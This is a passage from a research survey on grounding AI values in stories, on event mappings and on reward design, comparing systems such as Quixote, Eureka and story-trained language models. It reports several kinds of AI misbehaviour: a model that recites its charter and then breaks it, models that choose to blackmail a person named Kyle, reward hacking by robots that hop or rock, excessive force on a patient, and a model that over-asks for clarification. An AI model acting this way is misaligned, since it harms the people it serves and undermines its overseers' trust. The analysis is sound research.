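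A rough calculation makes this less surprising than Baines and colleagues suggest. Suppose that the documents leave the model with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and that each conflicting example is ten times as likely if the dispatcher wants profit. One example moves the odds to 9 to 10, and a second moves them to 9 to 100. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they don't change the odds. Training a network doesn't follow this calculation exactly, as the 46% shows, but the documents may well determine which motive the model learns only when nothing else in training does. Commercial post-training contains plenty of examples that reward finishing the job, and some of them probably conflict with a norm that nobody thought to check.

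In another version, all the examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. This gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses. The model was therefore least reliable in following rules it had only seen described, and rules for unforeseen situations are usually of that kind.

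Later training can also wear a value away without contradicting it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that link AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of 26 questions, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions, the advantage was gone. (The comparison flatters the documents, which supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens against 0.19 million for the pairs.)

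### Stating a norm and following it

These experiments measure whether the model can state the norm, whether it follows the norm in a scenario resembling the documents, and whether it follows the norm in a task with tools.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked about important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved the documents, the model behaved better on most of the tests, including some that involved tools.

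The charter experiment most clearly shows the gap between what a model says and what it does. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time could recall its clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit, so an interviewer could not have told them apart. The researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of example assignments. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

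Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and conduct. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. But the models had received different amounts of training documents, which could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, as did the later Claude Opus 4.5.

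For the second outcome, the two-choice questions and the charter assignments show clear effects, at least when later training doesn't interfere. The evidence for the third is mixed, with a large improvement in Anthropic's email scenario, improvement on most of Google DeepMind's tests, and no average difference in OpenAI's. The email scenario involves tools, but it is a short staged dilemma with one obvious temptation. None of these studies reports how a story-trained agent behaves over a job lasting hours or days, where a norm might matter once, in the middle of routine work.

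Tests with tools can also mislead. Google DeepMind found that midtraining sometimes damaged a model's ability to call tools, and such a model may invent a reason for not acting. On a test of misconduct, that excuse can look like a principled refusal.

### Whether the grounding is solved or hidden

Advocates see the lack of an event mapping as a strength. The post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* welcomes Anthropic's adoption of the method and says that it works and generalises well. The best evidence for this view is that training on stories that weren't about blackmail reduced blackmail, and training on advice to users improved an agent's own conduct. Quixote could not have produced either result, because it rewarded only matched events.

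Sceptics reply that the mapping still exists but nobody can read it. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that capable models will recognise the stories as fabricated and learn to mistrust the people who made them. A reply in its comments proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference. Neither side has tested this worry on the more capable models it concerns.

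The charter experiment gives the sceptics firmer evidence, as does a smaller accident at Google DeepMind. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote example chats in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" A designer could have found such a mistake in Pharmacy World by reading the list of matches, but Google DeepMind had to build a program that searches the whole dataset for overused patterns.

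People still choose what the model learns from. Anthropic wrote the constitution, the prompt for the stories and the standards for rejecting documents, and it chose the tests used to judge whether the training worked.

The blackmail transcripts suggest that the advocates are right about grounding and the sceptics are right about inspection. Before the extra training, a model that chose to threaten Kyle often acknowledged in its reasoning that this could be considered blackmail. It made that connection without a table or a detector, but sent the threat anyway. The training had to change how much weight the model gave that recognition relative to its other goals, and asking the model whether something is blackmail doesn't measure that weight.

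## What the cases share, and how much is still specified by hand

For all the systems in the earlier sections, a person must write in some choices about good behaviour, or about what counts as an event, for the particular environment. The amount of this hand specification varies a great deal. In Pharmacy World, the researchers matched every event to an action. With a vision-language model, a designer writes a sentence, places a camera and checks some results.

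### The cases side by side

| System | Who wrote the stories | Who defined the events | What made the mapping | Numbers people tuned | New work for each environment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quixote, Pharmacy World | researchers, as a graph | researchers | researchers, by hand | base reward, step penalty | stories, mapping, base reward | agent stole |
| Quixote, Robbery World | paid online workers | clustering software | word similarity to the designers' labels | similarity threshold, reward scale | stories, labels, threshold | robber kept showing his gun |
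| Normative prior | authors of a comic | game designers, as commands | workers' descriptions, rated by a classifier | none reported; a formula combines ratings and reward | a description of every action | one set of descriptions led to more violence |
| Story Shaping | researchers or ChatGPT | software that extracts triples | identical triples | size of the story reward | a story in the game's own words | events in other words earned nothing |
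| Jiminy Cricket | no stories | game programmers | students' labels; a classifier for guidance | penalty, threshold | labels | classifier let theft through |
| Grana | no stories; a list of subtasks | user | model trained on boundaries that people marked | equal credit per subtask | a list for each task | rough work could still earn full credit |
| Vision-language models | no stories; a short description | designer | model trained on pictures and text | baselines, cut-offs | description, camera, some correct labels | robot opened the wrong drawer |
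| Motif, NetHack | no stories; game messages | game programmers | message text and a handwritten success check | discount for repeats, cut-off | prompt, success check | agent hallucinated the Oracle |
| Story-trained language models | language models, following people's prompts | nobody lists them | the model's weights | amount and mix of documents | tests | model quoted its charter and broke it |

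Only five of the nine start from stories. The other four show what it takes to recognise events without them.

In the lower rows of the table, people match fewer individual events to individual actions by hand, and write more prompts, labels and tests. Automating one step often creates work at another. For example, word matching in Robbery World relied on action labels written in the style of the stories, and triple matching in Story Shaping relied on stories written in the game's vocabulary.

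Mistakes are also harder to find further down the table, where there is no list of matches to read and a designer has to test the system instead. The last row may not show a mapping failure, since the model could reproduce the rule it broke.

### Does grounding bring hand specification back?

A sceptic can argue that a designer who turns to stories to avoid writing values by hand ends up writing them into the event mapping. The argument has four premises:

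1. A story gives an agent no reward until something links its events to the agent's actions or states.
2. The words of the story don't determine that link.
3. A person or a trained model therefore has to choose it.
4. Where a bad act is a cheaper route to the same result, this choice decides what the agent does.

Premise 1 holds for every system in the table that computes a reward from a story, but not for language models trained on documents, because that training changes the probability of an action without using a reward. This is a large exception, since many current agents are language models.

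Premise 2 is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Although "She bought bread" doesn't mention a shelf or a till, anyone who knows English and how shops work could pick the right one of the bakery's 300 state-action pairs. That knowledge isn't in the story, but nobody has to write it again for each bakery. For other sentences, such as "John threatened Sally", even a good reader couldn't pick the right pair.

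Premise 3 is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion. If a general model makes the mapping without instructions about this particular shop, the result isn't hand specification as defined above. The model learned from people's captions and labels, but those were written for other purposes. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that a person must choose the mapping for each environment. The only evidence for this is that designers have had to do so until now, for example by repainting a simulated robot or adjusting a threshold. Better models may reduce that work.

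Premise 4 has the best support, since the mapping determined whether the agent in Pharmacy World bought or stole. But the premise covers only events with a shortcut, and most events in that world had none. A designer could therefore check the mapping more carefully for paying than for entering buildings. This would require a list of shortcuts, which stories about honest customers don't provide.

The argument therefore shows that some of the most important choices are in the mapping, but not that a person has to make them again in every environment.

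### What people find easy to specify

One argument for using stories is that almost anyone can write one. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) provide some indirect support for this in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They showed videos of a simulated robot or car to 15 people without AI expertise and asked them to specify the behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true. Each person did this for three tasks, which gave 45 goals and 45 rewards.

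Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. People were describing the events in order when they should have described the result. Quixote can use a description of events in order, because that is what a story contains.

When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, five participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. So the original gap probably came more from the presentation than from any general advantage of rewards. In the main study, writing a reward took about 1.8 times as long as writing a goal, and participants rated it as more work.

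All the participants chose from six or seven facts and four or five actions that the researchers had already defined, so the study tests how well people can state an objective after someone else has done the grounding.

Defenders can also argue that it is easier to say what an action is than to say how many points it deserves. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, show how badly even experts do at the second. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards:

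| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

With these numbers from one participant, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking from worst to best looks sensible. It earns about 0.3 per step there, or up to 60 in an episode, without risking the walk to the food.

Most of the experts (83%) ranked the states this way, without considering how the rewards add up. 53% of them submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. A reward that worked in one layout could also fail in another, even though there were only four numbers to choose. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid, but with food and water in opposite corners only 47% were.

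"Does this action count as buying?" is a simpler question because answering it doesn't require adding anything up. Booth and colleagues didn't test such questions, so this is an inference from how experts failed at the harder one. Somebody still has to set the reward for buying and the penalty for each step, and those numbers add up like any others.

### When a mapping pays for itself

The remaining arguments for stories are about reuse, since one mapping can serve many stories set in the same place and a trained recogniser can serve many places. An example with invented hours shows when this matters.

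Suppose that writing and testing a reward by hand takes 6 hours per errand. Mapping a shop's actions to events takes 20 hours, after which each errand takes 1 hour of collecting and processing stories. A learned recogniser takes 300 hours to build, 4 hours to check in each new shop, and the same 1 hour per errand. For E shops with n errands in each, the totals are:

- handwritten rewards: 6En
- stories with a mapping made by hand: 20E + En
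- stories with a learned recogniser: 300 + 4E + En

| Hours of work | 1 shop, 3 errands | 1 shop, 10 errands | 30 shops, 3 errands each | 30 shops, 10 errands each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rewards | **18** | 60 | 540 | 1,800 |
| Mapping by hand | 23 | **30** | 690 | 900 |
| Learned recogniser | 307 | 314 | **510** | **720** |

In a single shop, the handmade mapping takes less work than handwritten rewards once there are at least five errands. With only three errands per shop, it never saves work, however many shops there are, because the designer has to make a new mapping for each one. The recogniser does save work with three errands per shop, once there are at least 28 shops.

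The result depends heavily on the time spent checking. If each new shop needs 10 hours of checks instead of 4, the recogniser takes 690 hours for 30 shops with three errands each, and handwritten rewards again take less time. The wrong drawers and the hallucinated Oracle suggest that checks need to be thorough. The table also leaves out the harm from a theft that the checks miss.

The reuse argument has a further problem, because a designer who has the mapping can also use it without any stories, by writing "pay, then take the loaf" over the mapped events. If that takes her an hour, it takes as long as the story route. Reuse is therefore a good reason to build a mapping but not to use stories with it. The stories have to add something she wouldn't have thought of, such as a courtesy or an exception.

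### What studies of effort leave out

The available studies measure only parts of the work of specifying rewards by hand, not the total hours. Trial and error is the normal method. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had used it for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial and error for all eight publications whose authors described their process. These researchers typically added up several weighted terms and adjusted the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably.

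Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, counted the adjustments. They asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of recordings and knew which of each pair an expert preferred. Six of the participants also saw a score for their current weights. With no ties, it is

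(pairs where the weights agree with the expert − pairs where they disagree) / all pairs.

Weights that agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 3 would score 0.6.

Participants adjusted their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target in 20% of attempts for the group without the score and 63% for the group with it. The groups are tiny, and one perfect result and four complete failures would produce the same 20%. But if five trained people can average 50 adjustments and mostly fail, the sceptic's alternative of writing the reward by hand also takes a lot of work.

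The score also helped with an easier task, choosing between ready-made reward functions. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners this task for the food-and-water world, and access to the score raised their success rate by 41%. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) timed people as they designed rewards for grid worlds, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together.

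None of these studies measures total effort, and none compares handwritten rewards with stories. They also leave out the work of building detectors, which matters most for this comparison. The researchers supplied the eight terms for the spacecraft, the test for hunger, and the fact "the robot is holding the suitcase". Such detectors take almost no work in a simulator, but in a shop someone has to build them, whether the rewards are handwritten or come from stories.

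The amounts of money and time reported for the systems in the table, such as the price of crowdsourced stories or the time spent labelling games and videos, can't be added together because they come from different systems and each covers only part of the work.

### Reward code written by language models

A designer can also have a language model write the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods into one framework and compares six of them under matched conditions. The best-known is Eureka, which works in a loop:

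1. A language model reads a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes several reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement learning agent trains on each one.
3. Eureka keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on the task and reports to the model how each part of that reward changed during training.
4. The model revises the reward, and the loop repeats.

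In one round, the model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task. The agent trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. All eight came from the same model and the same task description, so success depends heavily on the selection in step 3.

That selection needs a measure of success, which a person has already written for Eureka. Eureka also benefits from source code with named variables for things like the position of the button. It automates the weighing of events and much of the tinkering that occupied the practitioners above, but it relies on an event detector that someone else has built.

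Other methods try to do without the measure. One, RDA, uses a vision-language model to rate how well each agent completed the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents an improved version that ranked above all but one of the published methods it was compared with, even though most of them had access to the official score. Its designers used official scores on four tasks while developing it, but this was a one-off effort, and the method also did well on other tasks. This is good evidence that recognisers can spread the work of specification across tasks.

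The official scores were often poor guides to how the agents behaved. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 for patient-care tasks and 0.26 for a humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained agents earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that scored about as well, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking on the spot.

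A robot that had to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The task description specified the goal but not how hard to press. A story about a good nurse might suggest that force matters, but it wouldn't give a limit in newtons, and a judge watching the video couldn't see the force. The researchers expect the gap between score and natural behaviour to grow as systems get stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective.

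### Learning what a value means

Research on value systems separates two questions that Quixote combines: what a value means in a particular setting, and how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the answer to the first a grounding function. For values v₁ to vₘ, it gives every possible course of action e a list of numbers,

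G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)),

where each number measures how well e serves one value. A second function combines the numbers according to one person's priorities. An event mapping says whether taking a loaf counts as buying it, while a grounding function could say how honest and how quick the whole visit was.

In their example, a driver can go through the city or take the motorway. The numbers are negative because they represent costs.

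| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | **−5.4** |

The driver takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to her and the city is faster. If the designer measures fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability numbers halve. The totals become −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, so the driver takes the city route, even though her weights and the roads haven't changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units, so a designer can't choose a grounding without also affecting the priorities.

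Separating the questions still has an advantage, because she can check each answer on its own. Quixote multiplies a reward by the similarity of the match, so a doubtful match lowers the reward just as a less important event would, and the final number doesn't show which of the two lowered it.

The researchers learn the grounding from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves a value than another. They then infer an agent's priorities from its behaviour. In a simulated fire, the two values were following good professional practice and saving people whatever the consequences. With 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned grounding ordered more than 98% of new pairs correctly. In a simulated road network, with 7,000 comparisons per value, it ordered all the new pairs correctly.

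These results make the method look better than it is, partly because a program generated the comparisons from the correct answers, so they contained no human error. In the road case, the network's three inputs were fuel use, discomfort and travel time, which were also the correct groundings for the three values, so it only had to learn which input to use for each value. The researchers prove that if a value is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen courses of action are enough, which here means four. Where the features don't already capture the value, many more comparisons could be needed. If each took 10 seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 28 hours per value.

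Behaviour didn't always reveal the priorities, even with an accurate grounding. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, but the method inferred a weight of about 0.15. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights led to almost the same routes. Predictions based on the inferred weights could be wrong on roads where speed and fuel economy conflict.

The method also assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the work. If the experts supplying the comparisons define a value differently, the learned grounding may be a mixture that none of them would accept.
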